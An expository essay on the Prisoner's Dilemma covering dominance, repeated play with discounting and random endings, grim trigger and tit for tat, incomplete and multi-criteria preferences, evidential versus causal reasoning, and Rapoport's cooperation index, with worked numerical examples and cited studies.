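# The Prisoner's Dilemma with discounted payoffs, reinvested payoffs and measured utilities: when cooperation becomes rational

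## The game and the terms needed to analyse it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use the game to model arms races, price wars and other situations in which people each act sensibly but all end up worse off. The case for defecting is very strong in a single round but weakens over many rounds. How far it weakens depends on whether the players know which round is the last, how much they care about later rounds, and what they can do with their winnings in the meantime.

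In the usual story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and hold them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

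Four payoffs describe the deal, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If both players cooperate, each gets the "reward", R = 3. If both defect, each gets the "punishment", P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the "temptation" payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator gets the "sucker's" payoff, S = 0. In the table, Tanya's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
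|---|---|---|
| Tanya cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Tanya defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating (T > R). If Cinque defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating (P > S). Defecting is better in both cases, so defection *dominates* cooperation and Tanya should defect. To reach this conclusion, she doesn't have to guess what Cinque will do, know how Cinque feels about prison, or believe that Cinque is rational. Cinque can reason in the same way, so they both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

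Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If both cooperate, either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0.

A player's payoffs stand for everything the player cares about, including any concern for the other player. If Tanya cared enough about Cinque's freedom, her payoffs would be different and the game might not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The players don't have to be criminals either. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each does better by keeping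 their own cap, whatever the other does, but both would be happier if they swapped than if they both kept their caps.

For repeated play, authors often add a condition, which *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) writes as 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round. The payoffs here satisfy it, since 6 is more than 5. Each player averages 2.5 a round by taking turns and gets 3 a round when both always cooperate.

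### The first experiment and Nash's reply

The game is older than the story about the prisoners. In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that worked on military strategy, had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in a row, with different payoffs for each player. Mutual cooperation paid half a penny to one player ("Row") and a penny to the other ("Column"). Mutual defection paid Row nothing and Column half a penny. If only one player defected, the defector earned one penny if it was Row or two if it was Column, and the cooperator lost a penny.

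If both players had defected throughout, Row would have finished with nothing and Column with 50 cents. If both had cooperated throughout, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that they actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents. Both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14, according to Skyrms (2022) in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, then Row defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

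Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people tend to play Nash equilibria. In *Some Experimental Games*, the published account, Flood (1958) proposed adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950.

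John Nash, who had just developed the equilibrium concept now named after him, read a draft of the report and disagreed with its conclusion. Flood and Dresher printed his comments, and Roth reproduces them. Nash wrote that the hundred rounds were "one large multimove game", in which each player could react to what the other had done, rather than a hundred separate tests of the theory. The only true equilibrium of that game was still for both to defect throughout. But Nash described another pair of strategies, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects ever after. In a game of a hundred rounds, this pair was "very nearly at equilibrium". A player who expects the other to follow it gains only by defecting at the very end, which would have been worth half a penny to Row and a penny to Column. Nash said the pair was a true equilibrium in a game with "an indeterminate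 stop point", or in an endless game with "interest on utility".

Nash's comments, printed in a footnote, distinguish games of fixed length from games of indefinite length, give two reasons why later payoffs might count for less, and describe a strategy that can sustain cooperation. Nash also proposed a better test of the one-round prediction, in which players would rotate opponents and not learn what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. Flood and Dresher welcomed the comments but kept their own interpretation.

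One pair of players is weak evidence about people in general, but Nash's objection doesn't depend on the data. If players can respond to earlier rounds, an argument about a single round does not automatically apply to a hundred rounds.

### Strategies for repeated play

A strategy in a single round is one move, but in repeated play it is what Nash called "a complete program of action", which specifies a first move and a move for every possible history before each later round. With two rounds, a player must choose a first move and a reply to each of the first round's four possible outcomes, which makes five decisions and 32 possible strategies. With three rounds, there are 21 decisions and more than two million strategies.

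Most of the analysis needs only a few simple strategies. A player using *always-defect* defects in every round. A player using *grim trigger*, the strategy in Nash's comments, cooperates at first, but after the other player's first defection they defect in every round. A player using *tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for tat became famous in the early 1980s, when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. The table shows how the three strategies differ against an opponent who defects only in round 2 (C for cooperate, D for defect).

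| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | C | C |

Once strategies include reactions, Nash equilibrium becomes a rather permissive test, because a pair of strategies can pass it and still contain foolish instructions for situations that never come up. Suppose Cinque always defects. Tanya defects too, but her strategy includes a rule that if she has ever cooperated twice, she will cooperate from then on. She never cooperates, so the rule never applies, and neither player can gain by changing strategy. But if she had somehow cooperated twice, she would keep cooperating with someone who always defects, and would earn 0 a round instead of 1.

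The economist Reinhard Selten argued for a stricter test in a 1975 paper. A pair of strategies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it remains a Nash equilibrium after every history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce. A "subgame" is the rest of the game after some history. The test matters because cooperation in repeated games depends on threats, and a threat is believable only if the player who made it would want to carry it out.

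Grim trigger's punishment is credible, as Skyrms points out, because once it starts both players defect forever, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect. But if Tanya's strategy is to cooperate "until the other player defects" and she defects by mistake, she will cooperate again in the next round, because Cinque hasn't defected yet. Cinque will by then be punishing her, so she will get 0 when she could have had 1 by defecting. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, define the strategy so that a defection by *either* player triggers permanent defection. That removes the problem, and it is the version to use wherever subgame perfection matters. The two wordings lead to the same play as long as nobody defects by mistake.

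Tit for tat generally fails the stricter test. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it back in the round after, and they keep alternating. Each then gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. Tit for tat requires this retaliation, even though a patient player would do better to ignore the original defection and go back to 3 a round.

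### What a later round is worth now

Whether a threat deters anyone also depends on how much the players care about the rounds in which it would bite. The *discount factor*, δ, measures this. It is the value now of one unit of payoff due next round, and it lies between 0 and 1. A unit due two rounds from now is worth δ × δ, or δ². The *present value* of three rounds with payoffs x₁, x₂ and x₃ is therefore

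V = x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃.

Take δ = 0.9, and suppose that Cinque plays grim trigger. If Tanya cooperates for three rounds, she gets 3 each time, and the present value is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13. If she defects from the start, she gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, which comes to 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 6.71. Cooperating is worth more. Now let δ = 0.2. Cooperating is worth 3 + 0.6 + 0.12 = 3.72, and defecting is worth 5 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 5.24. The payoffs haven't changed, but an impatient Tanya should prefer to defect. (If the game really stopped after round three and she knew it, she could do better than either plan at δ = 0.9 by cooperating twice and defecting at the end. That is where the trouble with known endings starts.)

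In a game with no last round, the sum has infinitely many terms, but it is finite if δ is below 1. If the payoff is x in every round, V equals x now plus the same endless stream starting one round later, discounted by δ. So V = x + δV, which gives V = x/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation is worth 3/0.1 = 30 and endless mutual defection 1/0.1 = 10.

Nash's phrase about interest describes the same idea. If a unit put aside now grows at a rate r before the next round, a unit due next round is worth 1/(1 + r) now. A rate of 25 percent per round corresponds to δ = 0.8.

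The "indeterminate stop point" gives the same sum by another route. Suppose that Tanya is perfectly patient, but that after each round there is a fixed chance p, the *continuation probability*, that another round follows. The second round takes place with probability p, and the third with probability p × p, because the game has to survive twice. Her expected total over the first three rounds is

x₁ + px₂ + p²x₃,

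which is the earlier formula with p in place of δ. If she is impatient and the game may also stop, each further round carries the weight δp. With δ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, for example, a unit due next round is worth 0.855 now. So a result about discount factors is also a result about continuation probabilities, provided that p stays constant and nothing the players do affects it.

Experimenters depend on this equivalence because they cannot run a game forever. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, the usual way to create an "infinitely repeated" game is to end it at random with a probability that everyone knows. If the game continues after each round with probability p, it lasts 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, or four rounds when p = 0.75. The game still ends, but the players never reach a round that they know to be the last, as Flood and Dresher's colleagues did.

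The equivalence holds for expected payoffs. Fréchette and Yuksel note that a risk-averse player may need a somewhat different discount factor before cooperation can be an equilibrium. Their subjects also responded somewhat differently to shrinking payoffs than to random endings.

### What "rational" means

People who disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate are sometimes using "rational" in different senses. In the strongest sense, a move is rational if it is required because it dominates every alternative, as defection does in a single round. If the game is repeated with no fixed end and the players are patient enough, defection is no longer required, because no strategy is best against every opponent. Always defecting does best against opponents who ignore past moves, but a patient player does better against grim trigger by cooperating every time.

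A weaker claim is that a move is rationally *permissible* because it belongs to some equilibrium. Nash's trigger strategies make cooperation rational in this sense. But as Dal Bó and Fréchette stress, when players are patient enough, both cooperation and defection are possible in equilibrium. Showing that cooperation can be an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that a rational player will cooperate, or that defecting is a mistake. Sometimes only one equilibrium survives, as when everybody knows which round is last and backward induction applies. The permissible move can then look required, but the argument for it is still more fragile than a dominance argument, because it relies on what each player believes about the other's rationality.

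Finally, a move can be *best given one's beliefs* about the other player. Suppose that δ = 0.9, that the game has no last round, and that Tanya is choosing between grim trigger and always-defect. She believes Cinque has chosen one of the same two strategies, with probability q that it is grim trigger. If she plays grim trigger, her expected payoff is 30q + 9(1 − q), because she gets endless cooperation if Cinque also plays it, and one round at 0 followed by endless mutual defection if he doesn't. If she always defects, her expected payoff is 14q + 10(1 − q). Grim trigger has the higher expected payoff when q is above 1/17, or about 6 percent, so she should start by cooperating if her estimate of q is above that threshold and defect if it is below.

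## What a ranking of outcomes settles in one round, and what numbers add

Tanya's argument for defecting rests on two comparisons, 5 against 3 and 1 against 0. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the payoffs are 1,000,001 for defecting alone, 1,000,000 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Tanya still gains one unit by defecting whatever Cinque does, so the dominance argument still holds. But if both defect, each ends up 999,999 worse off than if both had cooperated, and many people would hesitate to defect in this game.

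Let f be any function that gives larger outputs for larger inputs. If T > R, then f(T) > f(R), and if P > S, then f(P) > f(S). Defection therefore stays dominant if we replace each of Tanya's payoffs with f of that payoff. We can use a different increasing function for Cinque's payoffs, because we never compare her payoffs with his. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, gives an example in which each player's best payoff is 4 and worst is 1. The game would stay the same if we replaced one player's 4 with 12, the other's 4 with 12,468, and both 1s with −36.

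The argument for defecting also holds for some rankings with ties. If Tanya is indifferent between mutual defection and cooperating alone, defecting is sometimes better for her and never worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, and defecting still seems the rational choice in it.

So making mutual cooperation more valuable is not enough to justify cooperating in a single round if the ranking of outcomes stays the same. A defender of cooperation has to question either the ranking or the way Tanya uses it, which is to compare her two moves while holding Cinque's move fixed.

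### When a player cannot compare two outcomes

Tanya might not have a complete ranking. If she alone confesses, she goes free but harms Cinque. If both stay silent, she serves a short sentence but has stayed loyal to him. She may be sure that both outcomes are better than mutual confession and still be unable to say which of the two is better.

Being unable to compare two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to one outcome, such as an extra dollar on her release, would make her prefer it, but if she can't compare them, the extra dollar may leave her undecided. Her preferences then form a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared.

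John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of expected utility rules this out by assuming that preferences are complete. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a parallel theory without that assumption, which he thought was perhaps the most questionable one in the original. His example was someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a 75–25 lottery between coffee and tea, but prefers the lottery at 25–75, and won't name the odds at which the preference switches. Aumann saw no reason why a rational person should have to name them.

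In Aumann's theory, one can still assign a utility to each option so that a preferred option always has a higher number. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, and very different sets of numbers can represent the same person. If Tanya can't compare T with R, then utilities of 5 for T and 3 for R represent her preferences no better than 3 for T and 5 for R. (Two of the original theorems needed repair. Aumann (1964) showed, in a correction with the same title, that they hold if a finite number of linear functions define the ordering, as they do for a person who judges outcomes on a short list of criteria.)

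Equilibrium also needs a more careful definition when the ranking has gaps. With a complete ranking, saying that each player's move is at least as good as every alternative is equivalent to saying that no player has a better alternative. If a player can't compare their move with an alternative, the first condition fails, but the second can still hold. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) uses the second condition, so a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player strictly prefers to switch to another strategy.

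Suppose that neither Tanya nor Cinque can compare T with R, but that both prefer either of these to P, and P to S. Defection no longer dominates, because it isn't better than cooperation against a cooperator. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, since neither player prefers T to R. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperating would get S instead of P. The outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria, because the cooperator would rather defect.

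This works only if both players have the gap. If Cinque still prefers T to R, he will defect whatever Tanya does. If she knows that, her own preference between T and R no longer matters, and she will defect because she prefers P to S. She therefore has to know Cinque's preferences and trust him to act on them, whereas in the ordinary game she needed to know only her own payoffs.

Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, proved a general result that makes such games easier to analyse. A *completion* of a game fills in every missing comparison and keeps all the preferences that the players already have. The equilibria of the original game are exactly the outcomes that are equilibria in at least one completion. In the example, each player's gap can become T > R, R > T or a tie:

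- If both players come to prefer T, the result is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and only mutual defection is an equilibrium.
- If only one comes to prefer T, that player defects and the other follows, so again only mutual defection is an equilibrium.
- If neither comes to prefer T, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

Together these give mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the same two equilibria as before. They match because if Tanya already prefers to deviate from an outcome, she still does in every completion, so the outcome can't become an equilibrium. And if neither player prefers to deviate, we can fill every relevant gap in favour of staying put, which gives a completion where the outcome is an equilibrium.

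Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015) point out in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences* that a player who has no preference between the equilibrium move and some other move has no clear reason to stick to the equilibrium. They suggest a less demanding test, in which a player forms a view about which moves the opponent might make, without attaching probabilities to them, and avoids any move that is worse than some alternative against all of them.

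Either move passes this test for Tanya if she thinks Cinque might cooperate, and the same is true of Cinque. All four outcomes are then possible for rational players, including the one in which Tanya cooperates and Cinque defects. Kokkala and colleagues also prove that adding a preference can rule out moves but never restore one already ruled out. Being unable to compare T with R therefore removes the requirement to defect, but Tanya would have to settle that comparison to have a positive reason to cooperate.

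### Money and keeping faith

One way to do so is to separate the things she cares about and decide how much each is worth. In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (1956), Lloyd Shapley studied this problem in general, for payoffs that are lists of amounts, such as ships, men and money, with no known rate of exchange between them. Under the stricter of his two definitions of equilibrium, a player prefers one list to another if it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one.

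Shapley showed how to find the equilibria by weighting each item and adding up the results, which turns the lists into ordinary numerical payoffs. To find every equilibrium, the two players must be allowed different weights. Shapley worked mainly with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The result carries over to other games, but he thought the arguments for using equilibrium as the solution were "less compelling" there. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* (Roemer, 2005) extended the approach to general games and related it to a model in which each player is an organisation whose internal factions bargain with each other.

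Suppose the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are dollars, and Tanya also cares about keeping faith with Cinque, which she does by cooperating. Each outcome is then a pair, with her dollars first, followed by 1 if she has kept faith or 0 if she hasn't. If Cinque cooperates, she chooses between (3, 1) and (5, 0). If he defects, she chooses between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Either way, she earns more by defecting but keeps faith only by cooperating. If Cinque has the same two concerns, and neither player has a rate of exchange between money and faith, neither ever prefers to change their move, so all four outcomes are equilibria.

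Bade noticed more generally that incomplete preferences tend to produce many equilibria, because changes that a player definitely prefers are harder to find. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) uses worst-case estimates to guide players through what it calls the "jungle" of equilibria. But these estimates don't help Tanya, because the worst she can get is (0, 1) if she cooperates and (1, 0) if she defects, and she can't compare the two.

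If she also values keeping faith, we can write her utility as the money she receives, plus λ if she cooperates. Her payoffs become 3 + λ for mutual cooperation, λ for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating is then better against a cooperator if 3 + λ > 5, or λ > 2, and better against a defector if λ > 1.

| Value of keeping faith | Best move if Cinque cooperates | Best move if Cinque defects | Dominant move |
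|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | Defect | Defect | Defection |
| λ between 1 and 2 | Defect | Cooperate | None |
| λ above 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperation |

In the middle row, Tanya cooperates with Cinque only if he betrays her, because keeping faith costs her one dollar against a defector and two against a cooperator. If λ = 1.5, she will give up one dollar to keep faith but not two.

In this range her choice depends on c, the probability she assigns to Cinque cooperating. Her expected utility is 3c + λ if she cooperates and 5c + (1 − c), or 1 + 4c, if she defects. Cooperating is better when c is below λ − 1. With λ = 1.5, she should cooperate if she thinks Cinque is less than 50% likely to cooperate.

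Most people's idea of keeping faith is probably more conditional than this. Suppose instead that Tanya values her loyalty only if Cinque is loyal too, so she gains λ only when both cooperate. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + λ to her, and her other payoffs stay at 5, 1 and 0. Cooperation never dominates, however large λ is, because if Cinque defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

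But if λ is above 2, Tanya prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone. Game theorists call this game a *stag hunt*, after a story about two hunters who must work together to catch a stag. If both players feel this way, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Tanya should cooperate if c is above 1/(λ − 1), which is a half when λ = 3. So a player who puts a fixed value on loyalty may be more tempted to exploit a trusting opponent, while one whose loyalty is conditional has more reason to cooperate the more she trusts her opponent.

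Tanya doesn't need to know λ exactly. Kokkala and colleagues represent a player's uncertainty about their own priorities as a range of acceptable weights, and say that the player prefers one outcome to another if it is at least as good for every weight in the range and better for some. Using the original, unconditional λ, Tanya should still defect if she knows only that it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and cooperate if she knows only that it is between 3 and 10. Her choice remains open only when the range crosses 1 or 2 in a way that changes what she should do.

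Weighting the criteria can miss equilibria in larger games. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues give an example in which a player's three moves yield (4, 4), (3, 6) and (6, 3) on two criteria. Neither alternative is better than (4, 4) on both criteria, so the player has no reason to abandon it, yet no set of weights makes it the best of the three. It scores at least as high as (3, 6) only if the first criterion has at least twice the weight of the second, and at least as high as (6, 3) only if the second has at least twice the weight of the first. This problem can't arise with only two moves. If neither outcome is better on every criterion, some weights favour one and some favour the other, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma a weight on keeping faith covers every case.

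### Whether it is still a Prisoner's Dilemma

The obvious objection is that none of this shows that cooperation is rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If λ is above 2, Tanya prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone, so R > T and the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. Payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so anyone who writes down 5 and 3 and then adds a concern for loyalty is correcting a mistake in the original payoffs.

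For *revealed preference* theorists, this is true by definition, because they take a preference to be nothing more than a pattern in what someone chooses. On their view, if Tanya would cooperate with a known cooperator, then she prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone, and mutual cooperation must have the higher number.

Hausman rejects this view but ends up with a similar restriction on the payoffs. For him, preferences are mental states that combine with beliefs to explain choices. They are "total subjective comparative evaluations", so they take in everything that matters to the person. If payoffs represent such evaluations, Tanya's loyalty is already included in them. Hausman's objection to revealed preference draws on the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. He points out that the payoffs represent Tanya as preferring the outcomes in which Cinque cooperates, but she doesn't choose Cinque's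 move, so her behaviour in the game can't reveal that preference.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks the usual story fails to convey this because hardly anyone can really pretend not to care about an accomplice, so he describes a case meant to remove that sympathy. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the substance that would cure them is also useful to an agent from another dimension that cares only about making paperclips. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the agent gains two paperclips. If only the humans defect, three billion live and the agent gains none. If both defect, one billion live and the agent gains one. If only the humans cooperate, nobody is saved and the agent gains three.

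Here most people really would prefer to defect alone, and the argument for defecting fully applies. In the comments below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson replied that most textbooks already say the payoffs include everything, and that students mishear it. Yudkowsky answered that telling people this has little effect if the example contradicts it.

Concern for others also abolishes the dilemma less easily than one might expect. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, considers two players who each care about their own money and about the other's satisfaction with the money the other gets. If both players give these two concerns exactly equal weight, they rank the outcomes identically. They then can't be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because in one, each player's favorite outcome is to be the only defector, and that is the other player's least favorite.

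But a small change in the weights brings the dilemma back. In Tilley's example, both players get $20 if both choose C and $19 if both choose D. If only one chooses D, that player gets nothing and the other gets $40. Suppose each puts a weight of 0.45 on their own money and 0.55 on the other's. Against a player who chooses C, choosing D is worth 0.55 × 40 = 22 and choosing C is worth 20. Against a player who chooses D, choosing D is worth 19 and choosing C is worth 0.45 × 40 = 18. D dominates because each player gives slightly more weight to the other's money than to their own, so they end up with $19 each when both would have preferred $20 each.

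The objection is right about the theorem. If T > R and P > S in a player's complete evaluation, and the other player's move doesn't depend on theirs, no appeal to loyalty can show that cooperating is better. But someone deciding what to do starts with money, prison sentences or whatever else is at stake, and has to work out what they prefer overall. Telling Tanya that she should defect because she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that λ is below 1, which is what she needs to find out. For the same reason, if an experimenter pays people 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars and they cooperate, this doesn't show that they chose a dominated move, because their overall preferences may have made it a different game.

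In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) goes further, arguing that it can be rational to change one's preferences. He starts from the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that a rational player would adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, because such players do well together. MacIntosh objects that once the other player has chosen, the disposition has served its purpose, and a player whose preferences haven't changed does better by dropping it and defecting. If the player can't drop it, the disposition forces them to cooperate, so cooperating isn't a rational choice.

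His alternative is for Tanya to revise her preferences so that she wants to cooperate with people who have suitable preferences. She then has no reason to defect later, because she now prefers to cooperate. She also does better by her original preferences, getting 3 instead of 1. But this requires a stage before the game in which players can change their preferences and let each other see the change. If Cinque can't see Tanya's preferences, changing them has no effect on his move, and her original preferences give her no reason to change them.

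### An opponent who is likely to make the same move

The size of the payoffs does start to matter, even with the ranking fixed, if Tanya thinks that Cinque's choice is related to her own. In the extreme case, he is an exact replica of her and will reason to the same conclusion. They will then both cooperate or both defect, and since she prefers 3 to 1, it seems that she should cooperate. A weaker resemblance may be enough. Suppose that whichever move she makes, there is a probability q that Cinque makes the same one. Her expected payoffs are

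cooperate: qR + (1 − q)S = 3q

defect: qP + (1 − q)T = q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3q > 5 − 4q, which means that q has to be above 5/7, or about 71 percent. In general, the condition is

q > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

This threshold depends on how far apart the payoffs are. If R rises from 3 to 4.9 and the other payoffs stay the same, the ranking doesn't change, but the threshold falls to about 56 percent. If R is 1.1, the threshold rises to 98 percent. It is always above 50 percent, because R − P is always smaller than T − S.

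The calculation uses *evidential decision theory*, in which Tanya judges each move by what she would expect to happen given that she makes it. Her own choice therefore counts as evidence about Cinque's. She expects more from cooperating only if he is sufficiently more likely to cooperate when she does. If the chance that he cooperates is 80 percent whatever she does, she expects 2.4 from cooperating and 4.2 from defecting. If it is 90 percent when she cooperates and 40 percent when she defects, she expects 2.7 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

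Under *causal decision theory*, Tanya should count only what her move brings about. The two prisoners are in separate cells, so nothing she does can change what Cinque does, and she should use the same probability, c, that he cooperates for both of her moves. She expects 3c from cooperating and 1 + 4c from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + c, whatever c is. This is the dominance argument with probabilities added, and the size of the payoffs no longer affects the answer. If Cinque is her replica, she may predict from her own defection that he will defect too, and she may regret it. But on the causal view, cooperating would have left her worse off, given what he was going to do.

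The same disagreement arises in *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. You see two boxes, a transparent one containing a thousand dollars and an opaque one containing either a million dollars or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box if they predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque one contains, but people who take only the opaque box tend to leave with a million.

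David Lewis argued that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces a problem of this kind. Suppose Tanya and Cinque can each claim a thousand dollars, and each also receives a million if the *other* doesn't claim. Claiming is defecting, and it corresponds to taking both boxes. Cinque's choice determines whether Tanya gets the million, and her choice is evidence about his, much as a choice of boxes is evidence about what the predictor did. The payoffs are T = 1,001,000, R = 1,000,000, P = 1,000 and S = 0, in the order a Prisoner's Dilemma requires. The threshold for q is 1,001,000/2,000,000, or 50.05 percent. An evidential decision theorist would therefore cooperate with an opponent who is only slightly more likely than not to make the same choice, but at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that probability would have to be much higher.

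Lewis took the link between Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that the two theories give different advice even in fairly ordinary situations, because people often have to choose alongside others who think as they do. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez dispute the link, arguing that the two puzzles differ in important ways. Philosophers remain divided over what to do in either puzzle.

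The causal reply seems stronger if the aim is to choose the better of two moves while the other player's move stays fixed, as in the one-round game. The evidential argument is strongest when the players are near copies, because then two of the four outcomes in the table can hardly occur. In either case, the disagreement is about what Tanya should hold fixed when she compares her options, and neither her ranking of the outcomes nor more precise payoffs can settle that.

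### Rapoport's index

Anatol Rapoport, who ran many of the early experiments on the game, proposed a single number to measure how favourable a set of payoffs is to cooperation:

K = (R − P)/(T − S).

The numerator is what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. The denominator is the difference between a player's best and worst payoffs. K lies between 0 and 1, and for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 2/5. The threshold for cooperating with a similar player is 1/(1 + K), so when K is higher, a weaker resemblance is enough.

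K makes sense only if the payoffs are *cardinal utilities*, whose differences are meaningful. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If we multiply every payoff by 10 and add 7, the payoffs become 57, 37, 17 and 7, and K is still 0.4. Squaring the original payoffs gives 25, 9, 1 and 0, which keeps their order but lowers K to 0.32. The dominance argument still holds after squaring, but the threshold for q rises from about 71 to 76 percent.

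The index also leaves out differences that could matter. With payoffs of 5, 4.9, 2.9 and 0, K is again 0.4. But a player now gains only 0.1 by exploiting a cooperator and loses 2.9 by cooperating with a defector, compared with 2 and 1 in the standard version. Someone who values keeping faith at 0.5 would defect against a known cooperator in the standard game but cooperate with one here. An evidential decision theorist who considers only the chance that the two players' choices match would treat the two games the same.

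There is some evidence that both the payoffs and the resemblance between players affect what people do. In the psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory, people cooperate if they see the other player as similar enough to themselves, and the threshold is the same as the one above. In one experiment, 215 undergraduates played single rounds with thresholds of 0.63 or 0.80, which correspond to K of about 0.59 and 0.25. Fischer also led some students to see their opponents as more similar to themselves than other students did. The table shows how many cooperated.

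| | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.63 (K ≈ 0.59) | 33% | 59% |
| Threshold 0.80 (K = 0.25) | 25% | 34% |

Overall, 46 percent cooperated in the game with the lower threshold and 30 percent in the other, although defecting earned more money in both whatever the opponent did. Similarity raised cooperation by 26 percentage points in the lower-threshold game and by 9 in the other.

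These results fit Fischer's theory, but they don't show that the students were reasoning as evidential decision theorists. People may care more about someone who seems similar to them, which would make them value cooperating more. The same doubt applies to research on real twins, who cooperate with each other more often than strangers do. Nobody seems to have suggested that they do so because of the replica argument.

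## Open-ended repetition with a common discount factor

In a single round, Tanya can't affect Cinque's move, so causal decision theorists tell her to defect. If they play repeatedly, his next move can depend on what she does now. She may then have an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, even if she feels no loyalty to Cinque and doesn't think he resembles her. Its strength depends on how he would respond to a defection and how much she cares about later rounds. We assume for now that the game has no known last round and that both players have the same discount factor, δ, and know it.

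### The threshold for grim trigger

Suppose Cinque plays grim trigger. If Tanya always cooperates, he does too, and she gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets T once. From the next round on, Cinque defects whatever she does, so she should keep defecting and take P each time. That stream of P starts one round late, so it is worth δP/(1 − δ), and the whole plan is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

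R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ, which is positive, gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP = T − δ(T − P).

Moving the δ term to the left and R to the right gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5.

| δ | Always cooperate: 3/(1 − δ) | Defect from now on: 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
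| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | Defect |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | Equally good |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | Cooperate |

Defecting gains Tanya 2 now but loses her 2 in every later round. The present value of those losses is 1.33 at δ = 0.4, which is less than her gain, and 3 at δ = 0.6, which is more.

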